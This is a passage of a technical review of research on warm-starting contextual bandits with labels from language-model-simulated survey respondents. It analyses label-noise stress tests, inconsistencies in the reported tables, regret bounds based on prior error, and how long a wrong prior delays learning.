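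The highest rate in the random test was equivalent to 35% flips, a level at which a warm start still helps. Harm should begin at about 86% random replacement, which the test did not reach. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that a warm start tolerates random errors better than flips. The two procedures have the same effect when they change the same share of labels, such as a fifth.

### Results for the other surveys and models

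For all four models and three surveys, Bayley and colleagues report results at flip rates of 0, 30 and 50%. These are the results with 10,000 labels:

| Survey | Model | No flips | 30% flips | 50% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | GPT-4o | +11.52 ± 0.75 | +7.49 ± 0.93 | −7.78 ± 4.04 |
| Vaccines | GPT-3.5 | +9.45 ± 1.17 | +7.44 ± 1.34 | −8.07 ± 3.45 |
| Vaccines | Llama 3.1 | +10.57 ± 0.96 | +5.38 ± 1.92 | −5.32 ± 3.06 |
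| Vaccines | Qwen 3 | +7.08 ± 1.15 | −1.34 ± 1.61 | −10.40 ± 2.77 |
| Immigration | GPT-4o | +0.45 ± 1.58 | −2.06 ± 2.82 | −4.60 ± 2.73 |
| Immigration | GPT-3.5 | +0.04 ± 2.22 | −2.63 ± 2.54 | −4.60 ± 2.73 |
| Immigration | Llama 3.1 | −1.40 ± 2.86 | −3.81 ± 4.63 | −3.31 ± 6.29 |
| Immigration | Qwen 3 | +0.18 ± 2.13 | −2.65 ± 3.20 | −4.78 ± 6.02 |
| Travel | GPT-4o | +3.78 ± 0.91 | +2.21 ± 0.95 | +1.12 ± 1.10 |
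| Travel | GPT-3.5 | +2.63 ± 0.76 | −1.69 ± 0.91 | −2.23 ± 1.19 |
| Travel | Llama 3.1 | +0.80 ± 0.89 | −3.63 ± 2.24 | −7.19 ± 1.35 |
| Travel | Qwen 3 | −2.52 ± 2.56 | −2.10 ± 2.31 | −0.62 ± 1.27 |

With 30% of labels flipped, only four of the twelve priors still reduced regret, and three of those four were for vaccines. The 30% threshold depends on how good the prior was before the flips. A prior that reduces regret by 11% without flips can still help with a good deal of noise, while one that reduces it by less than 1% soon stops helping.

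On the immigration survey, the benefit also shrank as the number of clean labels grew. With GPT-4o, it fell from 1.75% with 1,000 labels to 0.96% with 3,000 and 0.45% with 10,000, and it also fell at each step for the other three models. On the vaccine survey, more labels helped all four. More labels should also have helped on immigration if those labels were merely noisy, so the shrinking benefit suggests misalignment. Most of the individual differences lie within their confidence intervals, so the evidence depends on the agreement among the four models. Bayley and colleagues nevertheless count immigration with GPT-4o or Qwen among the aligned cases in which a warm start still helps under moderate corruption, but their own table offers little support for this.

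Two of the priors in the table raised regret with no added noise, Qwen's on travel by 2.52% and Llama's on immigration by 1.40%. Both intervals include zero, though Qwen's barely does. Smaller sets of Qwen labels also raised regret on the travel survey, by 1.44% ± 0.96 with 1,000 labels and 2.36% ± 1.87 with 3,000. These results are firmer evidence of harm because their intervals exclude zero. A language model's own errors can therefore probably make a warm start worse than no warm start, but the increases in regret measured so far are a few per cent, far below the 32% from the vaccine prior with 70% flips.

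In Bayley and colleagues' table, the extra regret from Qwen's travel prior with 10,000 labels fell from 2.5% with no flips to 0.6% with half the labels flipped. They write, however, that the prior got steadily worse as they added noise, and most steeply under flipping. The fall could happen if Qwen's simulated preferences conflicted with those of real travellers, because flips would then weaken a wrong preference. The intervals are too wide to confirm this, and the smaller sets of labels show no clear trend.

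The travel results at 50% flips are also odd because they differ between models. Flipping half the labels makes them random, whichever model supplied them, so all four priors should do about equally badly. On vaccines, all four raised regret by 5 to 10%. On travel, the change in regret ranged from a 1.1% decrease with GPT-4o to a 7.2% increase with Llama, and Llama's interval doesn't overlap any of the others.

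One possible explanation is that all ten runs shared a single corrupted dataset. Any set of 10,000 coin tosses contains some accidental pattern. If the same pattern enters every run, averaging cannot remove it and the confidence interval does not reflect it. Bayley and colleagues describe their largest sweep as eight synthetic datasets and a cold start, with ten runs of each, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. Drawing new flips for every run would show whether it is correct.

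### Two snapshots of GPT-3.5

Bayley and colleagues also compared labels from two snapshots of GPT-3.5, one that OpenAI offered in January and February 2025 and one it offered that September and October. With 1,000 labels, the older snapshot did better on the vaccine survey, and the gap was at least as striking on immigration, where 1,000 clean labels from the older snapshot cut regret by 13.0% ± 2.4 and 1,000 from the newer one cut it by 0.9% ± 0.8. With 10,000 labels, the reduction fell from 4.0% with the older snapshot to almost nothing with the newer one. On travel, it fell from 4.1% to 2.6%.

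The researchers call this alignment drift. An operator who tested GPT-3.5 on the immigration survey early in the year and generated new labels in the autumn would have lost nearly all the benefit, even though the model's name in the code stayed the same.

Some of the difference between the snapshots may be due to chance. On the vaccine survey, 1,000 labels from the older snapshot still reduced regret by 7.7% ± 2.7 after the researchers had flipped half of them. Flipping half the labels made them random, so the benefit cannot have come from GPT-3.5's knowledge. A chance pattern in that one corrupted dataset could explain it, and clean datasets also vary by chance, depending on which people and vaccines they include. Generating several independent datasets from each snapshot would show how much of the difference is due to drift in the model.

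The comparison also lists the same three results for both snapshots on the vaccine survey with 10,000 labels: +9.45 ± 1.17, +7.44 ± 1.34 and −8.07 ± 3.45. Two separate sets of experiments would almost never agree to two decimal places on all six figures, so someone probably copied one column into the other table. Bayley and colleagues interpret the match as similar performance by the two snapshots at that size, but if the numbers were copied, they are not evidence of this.

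The immigration results also repeat a value, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both at −4.60 ± 2.73 for 10,000 labels and 50% flips. These repetitions are in the April 2026 preprint. Bayley and colleagues also published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, so the affected figures can be checked against the journal version. The repetitions don't affect the detailed GPT-4o results for vaccines. The count of four surviving priors doesn't depend on the copied column either, because GPT-3.5 also reduced regret by 7.1% with 3,000 vaccine labels and 30% flips.

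### Noise that weakens a preference and noise that biases it

Zhang and colleagues had earlier tested warm starts with three kinds of label noise. The first replaces a label with one drawn uniformly from all classes. The second shifts it to the next class in a fixed order, which is the same as flipping when there are two classes. The third replaces it with the most common class in the dataset, to imitate an annotator who sometimes gives the usual answer without looking.

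To describe how useful such data remain, they define (α, Δ)-similarity. Here α and Δ are unrelated to LinUCB's exploration parameter and to the gap between synthetic and real weights. A policy is a rule that picks an option for each context, and π* is the policy with the lowest average cost for real users. A policy's excess cost is its average cost minus that of π*. The warm-start data are (α, Δ)-similar to the real data if every policy π under consideration satisfies

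excess cost of π in the warm-start data ≥ α × (excess cost of π for real users) − Δ.

When α is large, a policy's real faults show up clearly in the warm-start data. Δ limits how far the data can make a bad policy look better than it is. If a learner finds a policy that does at least as well as π* in the warm-start data, the left side is zero or negative, so the policy's real excess cost is at most Δ/α. If Δ = 0, the policy is as good as π* for real users too. If Δ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, its cost could still be up to 0.2 higher per round than that of π*, and more labels of the same kind would not lower that limit.

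Uniform random labels leave Δ at zero. If a policy picks the wrong class for a share e of the clean examples and there are K classes, its error rate on the corrupted ones is

(1 − p)e + p(K − 1)/K.

The second term is the same for every policy, so the noise multiplies every difference between policies by 1 − p and leaves their order unchanged. The data are (1 − p, 0)-similar. Even with 90% random labels, the best policy ranks first if there are enough examples.

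For the other two kinds of noise, Zhang and colleagues use a general result. If each label stays correct with probability at least 1 − p, the data are (1, 2p)-similar, whatever form the errors take. This worst-case guarantee is often too pessimistic. At 30% corruption, it ensures only that a policy that looks best in the warm-start data has a cost per round at most 0.6 higher than that of π*. At 50% or more, it guarantees nothing, since costs lie between 0 and 1.

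Independent flips between two options are much less harmful than that bound allows. Flipping at a rate p below 50% is equivalent to random replacement at rate 2p, so the data are (1 − 2p, 0)-similar. These flips weaken the model's preferences without biasing them. Flipping reverses the preferences in Bayley and colleagues' labels only at rates above 50%, although they chose it to represent systematic bias. The losses at lower rates come from trusting the labels as much as before, even though they are less informative.

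With three or more options, the type of label error matters even when well under 50% of the labels are corrupted. Suppose one type of user chooses options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Replacing 30% of the labels with uniformly random ones changes these shares to 0.38, 0.345 and 0.275, so option 1 is still the most common. Shifting 30% of the labels to the next option, with 3 going back to 1, changes them to 0.355, 0.365 and 0.28. Option 2 is now the most common, and a learner that treats the labels as correct will recommend the wrong option to these users.

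Replacing labels with the majority's choice mainly harms people with unusual tastes. For example, suppose a small group chooses the less popular of two vaccines 60% of the time. If a quarter of all labels are replaced with the more popular vaccine, the group's labels favour the popular vaccine by 55 to 45. The labels of people who already prefer the popular vaccine only become more one-sided. A language model that gives an average person's answer when it should imitate someone unusual would produce similar errors, and its overall error rate could still look low.

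The experiments by Zhang and colleagues fit this distinction. When they replaced a quarter of the warm-start labels at random, the learners ranked in the same order as with clean labels, but with smaller gaps between them. When the labels were shifted instead, ignoring the warm start helped.

### How the errors of simulated respondents cluster

Bayley and colleagues acknowledge that the errors they added are independent of one another, while a language model's errors depend on the person and the question. The same number of errors can do much more damage when they fall on the same people.

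Suppose 10% of 10,000 labels are wrong. If the errors are random, every group's preferences appear 20% weaker, and on the vaccine survey this reduced the benefit of GPT-4o's prior by only about one percentage point. If the model instead inverts every label for one group that makes up a tenth of the population, that group has 1,000 wrong labels and everyone else's are correct. If the learner keeps a separate tally for the group, and 60% of its members prefer longer protection, the tally starts at −200, and it takes about 1,000 of the group's own answers to cancel this. Since only one respondent in ten belongs to the group, that takes about 10,000 live rounds, slightly more than the whole vaccine survey contains. Until then, the group loses 0.2 per round, but the average loss across all respondents is only 0.02.

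For the immigration survey, Bayley and colleagues warn that a bandit would act on a model's demographic or ideological biases from its first live round. They recommend checking a prior for fairness as well as for regret. They also note that safety rules can make commercial models refuse or reshape answers on sensitive subjects, and that these rules change over time.

Errors can also depend on the order of the options. Suppose a model answers A in 20% of comparisons regardless of the descriptions. If the order is random, A is the option it would have chosen in half of those cases, so the effect is the same as flipping 10% of the labels. But if the prompt always lists the American vaccine first, this tendency becomes a preference for American vaccines, and more labels only reinforce it. Averaging over both orders, as Alamdari and colleagues do in their full method, removes this problem.

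Bayley and colleagues cite Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) and Kaiser and colleagues (2025) for evidence that the order and labelling of options distort simulated survey answers. Once researchers correct for these effects, the models' answers are often split almost evenly or distorted in other ways. Near-even answers would be a serious problem for a warm start, because the bandit would treat many almost uninformative labels as strong evidence.

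The wording of the prompt can push many labels in the same direction at once. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) tests a design in which a language model predicts, after each live round, the rewards the unchosen options would have given. A poorly framed prompt raised cumulative regret above that of the same bandit without a language model, even though the model had relevant knowledge. This design is not a warm start, but warm-start labels also depend on a prompt.

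In the travel experiment, Bayley and colleagues told the language model that some states had recently passed policies that weaken democratic principles before asking it to choose a destination. Miller and Smith had designed their survey to study how such policies affect travel, and recent news coverage was one of the attributes. Mentioning the policies before every comparison may have led the models to give them more weight than real travellers did. If so, all 10,000 labels would share the same bias. That bias could have contributed to the weak travel results, but the experiment cannot show whether it did because it used a fixed prompt for each survey.

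Trying several prompts does not necessarily solve the problem. According to Bayley and colleagues' summary, Cummins (2025) found that small choices in prompting, sampling and scoring can change whether simulated respondents seem to match real ones, and that no single configuration did well on every criterion. An operator who tries many prompts and keeps the one that best fits a small sample of real answers may have found one that matches them by chance. A fairer test would use one sample of real people to choose the prompt and another to measure the errors, separately for each group of users and each order of the options.

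## Why a wrong prior raises regret

Bayley and colleagues supplement their stress tests with a mathematical analysis, in which nearly all the damage from a bad prior depends on one number, the prior error B0. B0 combines how wrong the prior is with how confident it is, which is why a confident mistake adds so much regret. The analysis also gives a condition under which a warm start should beat a cold one, but it is far too strict. In a simple example, flipping 1% of the labels is enough to violate the condition, yet the vaccine warm start still helped with 40% flipped.

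### The error in a warm-started estimate

In an invented email campaign, four writing styles succeed with probabilities 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The feature vector x has a 1 for the style the learner sends and zeros elsewhere, so the true weights θ* are (0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3). A language model supplies 10,000 synthetic labels, 2,500 for each style.

The analysis assumes that the expected reward is exactly xᵀθ*, that no feature vector is longer than 1, and that the noise ξ in each reward has mean zero and tails no heavier than a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For rewards of 0 or 1, σ = ½ is large enough.

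Pre-training produces

A0 = XᵀX + τI and θ0 = A0⁻¹Xᵀỹ.

The rows of X are the synthetic feature vectors, ỹ is the list of synthetic labels, and τ is a constant that sets the learner's confidence before it receives any label. With τ = 1, A0 is a 4×4 diagonal matrix with 2,501 in each diagonal entry.

Let x_s and r_s be the features and reward of live round s. After t rounds, the matrix has grown to A_t = A0 + Σ x_s x_sᵀ, and the estimate is

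θ̂_t = A_t⁻¹(A0θ0 + Σ r_s x_s).

Writing each reward as x_sᵀθ* + ξ_s and subtracting θ* splits the error in two:

A_t(θ̂_t − θ*) = A0(θ0 − θ*) + Σ ξ_s x_s.

The first term on the right is the prior's error multiplied by its confidence. It is fixed at launch and is zero only if the prior is exactly right. The second term is the accumulated chance variation in the live rewards, which also affects a cold-started learner.

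To measure these vectors, the analysis uses a weighted length, ‖v‖_G = √(vᵀGv), which counts an error more heavily in directions where the matrix G is large. The prior error is

B0 = ‖θ0 − θ*‖_A0.

In the email campaign, B0 is about 50 times the ordinary distance between θ0 and θ*, because √2,501 is about 50. If the language model rates the second style at 0.75 instead of 0.5 and gets the others right, B0 is 50 × 0.25 = 12.5. With only 100 labels, the same mistake would give a B0 of 1.3.

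The prior's contribution to the error, measured with A_t, never exceeds B0, because live data only add to A0. For the chance term, Bayley and colleagues use a theorem that Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, proved for any learner that chooses its next question in the light of earlier answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance term stays below

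β_t = σ√(ln(det A_t / det A0) + 2 ln(1/δ))

in every round. The determinant, det, summarises how much information a matrix holds across all directions, so the ratio compares what the learner knows now with what it assumed at launch. Adding the two parts gives the central inequality:

‖θ̂_t − θ*‖_A_t ≤ β_t + B0.

For a learner that starts from zero with confidence λ in every direction, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use √λ·S where this report uses B0, with S an upper bound on the length of θ*. LinUCB's cold start has λ = 1, so its prior error is the length of θ*. *Meta-learning with Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Cella, Lazaric and Pontil, 2020) replaces the zero with a guess h from earlier tasks, such as learning previous users' tastes, and the term becomes √λ‖h − θ*‖. B0 extends this to a prior that is more confident about some features than about others.

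### From estimation error to regret

The inequality limits how far the learner can misjudge any single arm. The predicted reward of an arm with features x differs from the true expected reward by at most

(β_t + B0)√(xᵀA_t⁻¹x).

The same square root appears in LinUCB's exploration bonus. If the constant α in the bonus is at least β_t + B0, every arm's score is at least as high as its true expected reward.

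Suppose the learner sends the second style although the first is better. The second style's score is then at least the first style's score, which is at least the first style's true reward. The second style's score also exceeds its own true reward by at most twice its bonus, so the loss in that round is at most twice that bonus. A larger B0 requires a larger bonus, which allows a larger loss per round. If the operator keeps α small instead, the best style's score can fall below its true reward, the learner may keep passing it over, and the guarantee no longer applies.

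Bonuses shrink as the learner gathers data. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that the squares of the factors √(xᵀA_t⁻¹x), added up over all rounds, come to at most 2 ln(det A_T / det A0) when none of them exceeds 1. Total regret over T rounds is therefore at most

2(β_T + B0)√(2T ln(det A_T / det A0)).

With a fixed prior, this bound grows slightly faster than the square root of T, so the average loss per round tends to zero even if the prior is bad. *LLM-PriorCB* derives a similar guarantee for a related design in which a language model estimates rewards from text descriptions and each action has its own prior. Errors in the prior also widen the confidence radius in that design, but they do not stop the learner from improving.

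### How flips change B0

As in the stress tests, flipping labels at rate p pulls a success rate q towards one half. The expected label becomes

(1 − 2p)q + p,

so the true signal shrinks by the factor 1 − 2p, and every expected label gains the constant p. With 30% flips, the four success rates become 0.58, 0.50, 0.46 and 0.42.

In matrix form, the prior's error has three parts:

θ0 − θ* = [(1 − 2p)M − I]θ* + pA0⁻¹Xᵀ1 + A0⁻¹Xᵀε.

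Here M = A0⁻¹XᵀX, 1 is a column of ones, and ε is the chance variation in the synthetic labels. M is close to the identity matrix when there are many labels. The first part comes from the weakened signal, the second from the constant p, and the third from chance.

With many labels, the first part is close to −2pθ*. Its weighted length is about

2p × √N × s,

where N is the number of synthetic labels and s is the root-mean-square signal, meaning the square root of the average of (xᵀθ*)² over the synthetic questions. This is the sense in which Bayley and colleagues find that B0 grows roughly in proportion to the flip rate.

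The growth is fastest for features that the synthetic data cover well. If λ measures that coverage (in the email example, the number of labels for a style), the first part contributes

(τ + 2pλ)² / (λ + τ)

times the squared true weight to B0². With no labels and τ = 1, the factor is 1, as in a cold start. With 2,500 clean labels it falls to 0.0004, and with 10% of those labels flipped it rises to about 100. In this formula, a well-covered feature therefore goes from nearly harmless to a hundred times worse than a cold start, even though nine labels in ten are unchanged.

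The formulas cover flip rates p below 50%. For higher rates, Bayley and colleagues suggest reversing every label and using 1 − p as the flip rate, which requires knowing p.

### How misalignment changes B0

A language model can also produce a large B0 without added noise. If the synthetic labels fit the weights θ_real + Δ, where θ_real describes the real users, then with many labels θ0 is close to θ_real + Δ. B0 is then about √N times the root-mean-square difference between the rewards that θ_real and θ_real + Δ predict. For the style that the model overrates by 0.25, quadrupling the labels to 40,000 would double B0 from 12.5 to 25.

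A language model's prior is likely to be misaligned when the model has little relevant knowledge. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* contrasts domains where the model has such knowledge with opaque feature spaces, where adding its predictions worsens the learner's performance.

### Testing the condition for a helpful warm start

Bayley and colleagues compare the two learners' regret bounds and conclude that a warm start improves on a cold start if its B0 is smaller than the cold start's B0, which is the length of θ*. They write that this condition closely matches the observed change from helpful to harmful warm starts.

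In the email campaign, the condition allows little corruption. The length of θ* and the root-mean-square signal are almost exactly 1 and 0.5, respectively. With 10,000 labels, the flip term alone is 2p × 100 × 0.5 = 100p, which exceeds 1 when p is above 1%. With 1,000 labels, the term exceeds 1 when p is above about 3%.

The limit stays at about 1% when the other two parts of the error are included. The constant p offsets most of the lost signal, leaving 30p instead of 100p, because flipping moves the success rates towards one half rather than zero. But chance variation in the labels adds about 0.91 to the expected square of B0, and the squared length of θ* is only 0.99.

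With more features, even a perfect simulator can fail the condition. For labels of 0 or 1, chance variation alone can increase the expected square of B0 by as much as a quarter of the number of features, regardless of the number of labels. With 100 features, B0 would be about 5 for a language model that answers exactly like the real population. If θ* still had length 1, that prior would fail the condition.

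In the vaccine experiment, by contrast, the break-even rate stayed at 43 or 44% with 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 labels. The invented campaign is not a model of that survey, but the flip formula implies that the limit should fall by a factor of about three between 1,000 and 10,000 labels in any survey with the same kind of questions.

Part of the discrepancy comes from comparing only B0. A confident prior also reduces the logarithm in the regret bound, because live data then add proportionally less to the information assumed in the prior. In the bound that Cella and colleagues derive, B0 grows without limit as the confidence λ does, but the logarithmic factor shrinks just as fast, so the bound approaches a constant times T‖h − θ*‖. This limit describes a learner that never updates its estimate and repeats the same error in every round. The resulting bound is poor but finite, and it falls to zero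 if h is exactly right.

Comparing the full bounds for the email campaign, with σ = ½, a 95% guarantee and 10,000 live rounds, raises the limit on the flip rate from 1% to about 40%. The agreement with the vaccine result is a coincidence. With 1,000 synthetic labels, the same comparison gives a limit of 55%, but at that flip rate the labels favour the worst style. The cold-start bound in this calculation, about 6,400, is also more than the 4,000 that sending the worst style every time would lose.

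This exposes a more basic weakness in the condition, which compares two upper bounds on regret. A lower upper bound does not prove that a learner loses less. Proving that would require a lower bound on the cold start's regret. Bayley and colleagues list lower bounds as future work but still describe warm starts that meet the condition as provably better.

### Why moderate flips preserve the ranking

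B0 measures how far the predicted rewards are from the true ones, but regret depends only on which arm the learner chooses. Below 50%, flips bring the expected labels closer together without changing their order:

| Labels flipped | Style 1 | Style 2 | Style 3 | Style 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 42% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
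| 70% | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Two priors with nearly equal B0 can lead to very different regret. With 42% flips, the prior's B0 is about 12.6, more than twelve times the cold start's, but the prior still ranks the best style first. Live answers then raise that style's estimate towards 0.7, which reinforces the right choice. The misaligned prior that rates the second style at 0.75 has almost the same B0, 12.5, but ranks the wrong style first. Each email in that style earns 0.2 less expected reward than one in the best style.

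Bayley and colleagues do not make this argument, but it follows from their formula for the expected labels. It would explain why the break-even rate hardly depends on the number of labels. The expected order reverses at 50% whether there are 1,000 labels or 10,000. The number of labels only affects how often chance changes the order and how much weight the learner gives it. With fewer labels, mistaken rankings are more common, but live answers correct them sooner. The break-even rate is somewhat below 50% because, as the coin-toss test showed, even labels that contain no information do harm.

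The constant p preserves the ranking exactly only if it adds the same amount to every arm's predicted reward. It does in the email campaign, because each style has its own weight. It also does in a model with an intercept, a feature that always equals 1. Without an intercept, the regression has to spread the constant over the other features, which can raise some arms' predicted rewards more than others.

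In the vaccine experiment, for example, the reward cannot be exactly linear in the features that Alamdari and colleagues used. Swapping the two vaccines turns x into −x, so if one vaccine's success probability were xᵀθ*, the other's would be −xᵀθ*, and the two would add up to 0. For a respondent who picks one of the vaccines, they must add up to 1. A natural fix is to write the success probability as ½ + xᵀθ*. Flips then leave the ½ unchanged and multiply xᵀθ* by 1 − 2p.

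The ½ still matters in LinUCB, which has no separate place to store it. Each synthetic label adds on average

[½ + (1 − 2p)xᵀθ*]x

to the vector b. If a coin decided which vaccine to recommend, the ½x terms would come with random signs and mostly cancel. But LinUCB picks the recommendation itself during pre-training, so these terms reinforce whatever it already prefers. An early wrong preference can partly sustain itself in this way, and more easily when flips have weakened the true signal. This may be another reason why the warm start stopped helping before 50%. Coding the reward as +½ for a match and −½ for a miss would remove the effect, and comparing the two codings would show how much it contributed.

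Misalignment has no such threshold, because whether it changes the best arm depends on the direction of Δ, and even a small Δ can change it when two arms are close. If the model rated every style 0.2 too high, B0 would be 20 and the ranking would not change. If it rated the second style 0.21 too high and the others correctly, B0 would be 10.5 and the best style would drop to second place.

### The estimates of B0

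To see whether B0 tracks the results of their experiments, Bayley and colleagues fitted one set of weights to each model's synthetic answers and another to the real survey answers, then computed the weighted distance between them:

| Survey | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | GPT-3.5 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 44.4 | 46.2 | 51.0 | 62.3 |
| Immigration | 56.2 | 59.2 | 57.1 | 56.9 |
| Travel | 26.9 | 28.2 | 28.1 | 28.9 |

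On all three surveys, the smaller a model's estimate, the more 10,000 clean labels reduced its regret, with no exceptions among the four models. If the two orders were unrelated, they would match on all three surveys by chance about once in 14,000 times. They also match with 3,000 labels on all three surveys, and with 1,000 labels on immigration and travel. They differ on vaccines with 1,000 labels, where GPT-3.5 cut regret by more than Llama despite having a larger estimate.

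This is good evidence that B0 contains information about the quality of a prior, but the exact matches are partly due to luck. On immigration, the reductions for GPT-4o, Qwen and GPT-3.5 are within half a percentage point of one another, and each confidence interval extends more than one and a half points either way, so repeating the experiment could easily change their order. The smaller label sets may also be subsets of the larger ones, in which case their results are not independent. The GPT-3.5 result for 10,000 vaccine labels is one of the figures that may have been copied between tables, though the other three models remain in order without it.

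The size of a difference in B0 is also a poor predictor of the size of the effect on regret. On travel, GPT-3.5 and Llama have almost identical estimates (28.1 and 28.2), but GPT-3.5 cut regret by 2.6% and Llama by 0.8%. On vaccines, their estimates differ by nearly 5, but their reductions differ by only about one percentage point.

B0 values can't be compared between surveys. Qwen's vaccine prior has the largest of the twelve estimates, 62.3, yet it reduced regret by 7%. The travel priors have less than half that B0, and one of them raised regret. Bayley and colleagues acknowledge that the scale of B0 depends on the survey's features and synthetic questions, and they use B0 only to rank priors within a survey.

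They did not estimate the cold-start value that their condition requires, although they could have estimated it from the length of the weight vector they had already fitted to the real answers. The GPT-4o vaccine prior would meet the condition only if the true weight vector had a length above 44.4. Raising efficacy from 50% to 90% had an average effect of 0.16. With features coded as 0 or 1, a vector of a thousand weights of that size would have a length of only about 5. The most successful prior in the experiment therefore probably fails the condition meant to identify helpful priors.

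If the estimates are based on 10,000 labels and τ contributes little, dividing the estimates by 100 gives the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of predicted rewards. For vaccines, this is between 0.44 and 0.62, which is surprisingly large for priors that helped. Much of the difference might come from the language model exaggerating people's preferences, because B0 counts an exaggeration the same as an equally large error that favours the wrong vaccine. If 60% of real people would choose a vaccine, the prediction is off by 0.4 whether the model chooses it every time or only 20% of the time, but it still favours the right vaccine in the first case.

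The estimate is also hard to use because it requires answers from real users, which a new campaign does not yet have. Bayley and colleagues envisage a lightweight check that would flag harmful priors before launch. An operator could run a small pilot survey, but B0 would be hard to estimate from it. With 100 features, 500 real answers and 10,000 synthetic ones, chance errors in an ordinary regression would produce a B0 of about 22 even if the language model imitated the population perfectly. The operator could instead count how often the prior picks the option that pilot respondents chose. This would need no regression, and it would not penalize a prior that exaggerates preferences but ranks the options correctly.

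## How long a wrong prior keeps doing harm

A bandit learner sees rewards only for the arms it chooses, so it corrects a prior that overrates an arm much sooner than one that underrates an arm. It chooses the overrated arm, gets lower rewards than expected and lowers its estimate. It avoids the underrated arm, so it gets no rewards that could raise the estimate. How long the arm stays underrated depends on how often the learner tries arms that look inferior.

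The vaccine experiments could not show this problem because a respondent's choice between two vaccines reveals the reward of both possible recommendations. LinUCB learns the same thing whichever one it makes, so the losses from flipped labels came from slow correction, not missing data. In a campaign with four email styles, however, a donor's response to one style does not reveal how she would have responded to the other three.

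### A better arm that the learner ignores

Zhang and colleagues construct a two-arm example in which a warm start hides the better arm. It has one parameter, Δ, the amount by which the warm-start data understate the reward of arm 2. With Δ = 0.1, and with their costs converted into rewards, the example looks like this:

| | Reward in the warm-start data | Reward from real users |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
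| Arm 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The rewards never vary, so chance plays no part. The learner starts with n examples, each of which shows the reward of both arms. It then runs UCB (upper confidence bound), a simpler relative of LinUCB without features. In live round t, each arm gets the score

average reward + 2√(ln t / (n + live trials of that arm)).

The learner chooses arm 1 until arm 2 has the higher score. During that time, arm 2's average stays at 0.45, so its score can rise only through the bonus, 2√(ln t / n). This bonus grows so slowly that doubling it means raising the number of rounds to the fourth power. With 1,000 examples, the bonus is 0.14 after 100 rounds and takes 100 million rounds to reach 0.27.

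Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a delay of order exp(1/Δ) after a number of examples of order 1/Δ³. For Δ = 0.1, these expressions equal about 22,000 rounds and 1,000 examples, but they leave out constants. The proof guarantees a delay of at least exp(Δ²n/16) − 1 rounds, which reaches 22,000 only with 16,000 examples. On the other hand, this guarantee ignores arm 1's own bonus and therefore understates the delay. Solving the exact condition for the first trial of arm 2 gives the following figures:

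| Misleading examples | Rounds before the first trial of arm 2 | Regret in those rounds | Cold-start regret over the same rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,040 | 52 | about 20 |
| 4,000 | 12,900 | 650 | about 150 |
| 16,000 | 780,000 | 39,000 | about 800 |

The harm comes from the delay before the learner first tries arm 2. After that trial, the learner recovers quickly. The reward of 0.55 raises the arm's average by more than the extra trial lowers its bonus, so the learner tries the arm again in the next round.

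LinUCB with a constant α can do worse, because the bonus of an untried arm does not grow. If each arm has its own weight, arm 2's score stays at about 0.45 + α/√n, while arm 1's score falls towards 0.5. The learner never tries arm 2 if α is below 0.05√n. With the α of about 2.4 that Li and colleagues' formula gives for a 95% interval, about 2,300 misleading examples are enough to stop the learner from ever trying arm 2. With α = 10, the value used in both language-model experiments, it takes 40,000. The guarantee that average regret shrinks even with a bad prior does not apply here, because α is too small for the prior error B0.

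### Thompson sampling with an improbable truth

Thompson sampling chooses each arm with the probability it currently assigns to that arm being the best. It therefore never completely abandons an arm whose probability is above zero, but it may take a long time to try that arm if the probability is small.

*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* examines the simplest case, with two arms and two candidate models of their rewards, one of which is true. Let ρ be the prior probability of the true model. Worst-case regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √(T/ρ) when ρ is small and to √((1 − ρ)T) when ρ is close to 1. For 10,000 rounds, the first expression is 1,000 at ρ = 0.01 and the second is 10 at ρ = 0.99. Both expressions omit constants, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much worse the poor prior can be.

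In the example behind the lower bound for poor priors, arm 2 succeeds half the time under both models. Arm 1 succeeds slightly more than half the time under the true model and slightly less under the false one. A learner that believes the false model chooses arm 2, but only arm 1's results can help it identify the true model. At ρ = 0.01, the learner initially chooses arm 1 about once in 100 rounds.

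The difference between arm 1's success rate and one half is 1/√(8ρT), or 0.035 for 10,000 rounds at ρ = 0.01. A larger difference would add more regret in each round, but the learner would need fewer trials of arm 1 to discover that its model is false. In this example, never choosing arm 1 would produce a regret of 354, while the theorem proves a regret of only about 4. The theorem shows how regret grows as the prior gets worse, but it is a poor guide to the actual amount.

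By the same analysis, live data seldom make a poor prior much worse, though they may be slow to correct it. If the true model is among the candidates, the inverse of its current probability has an expected value that stays constant from round to round. At ρ = 0.01, this inverse starts at 100. By a standard inequality for such processes, the chance that it ever reaches 10,000, where the true model's probability would be 0.0001, is at most 1%.

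The upper bounds cover only two arms and two models. The lower bounds extend to any countable set of models with two arms, provided nothing links the models to one another. Most practical priors link them, as when a beta prior makes success rates of 0.70 and 0.71 about equally probable, so the learner does not need to have singled out the exact true rate beforehand.

### Many short tasks with a slightly wrong prior

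A news site meets new readers all the time and has only a few chances to interest each of them. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, analyse this kind of problem. They assume that each reader's tastes are a draw from a true prior, while the learner uses a different one, and they compare the expected total reward of Thompson sampling under the two. Over H rounds with one reader, the wrong prior costs at most

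2H² × TV × B.

B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst arms. TV is the total variation distance between the priors, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. If the site believes 30% of readers prefer sport to politics and the true share is 31%, TV is at least 0.01.

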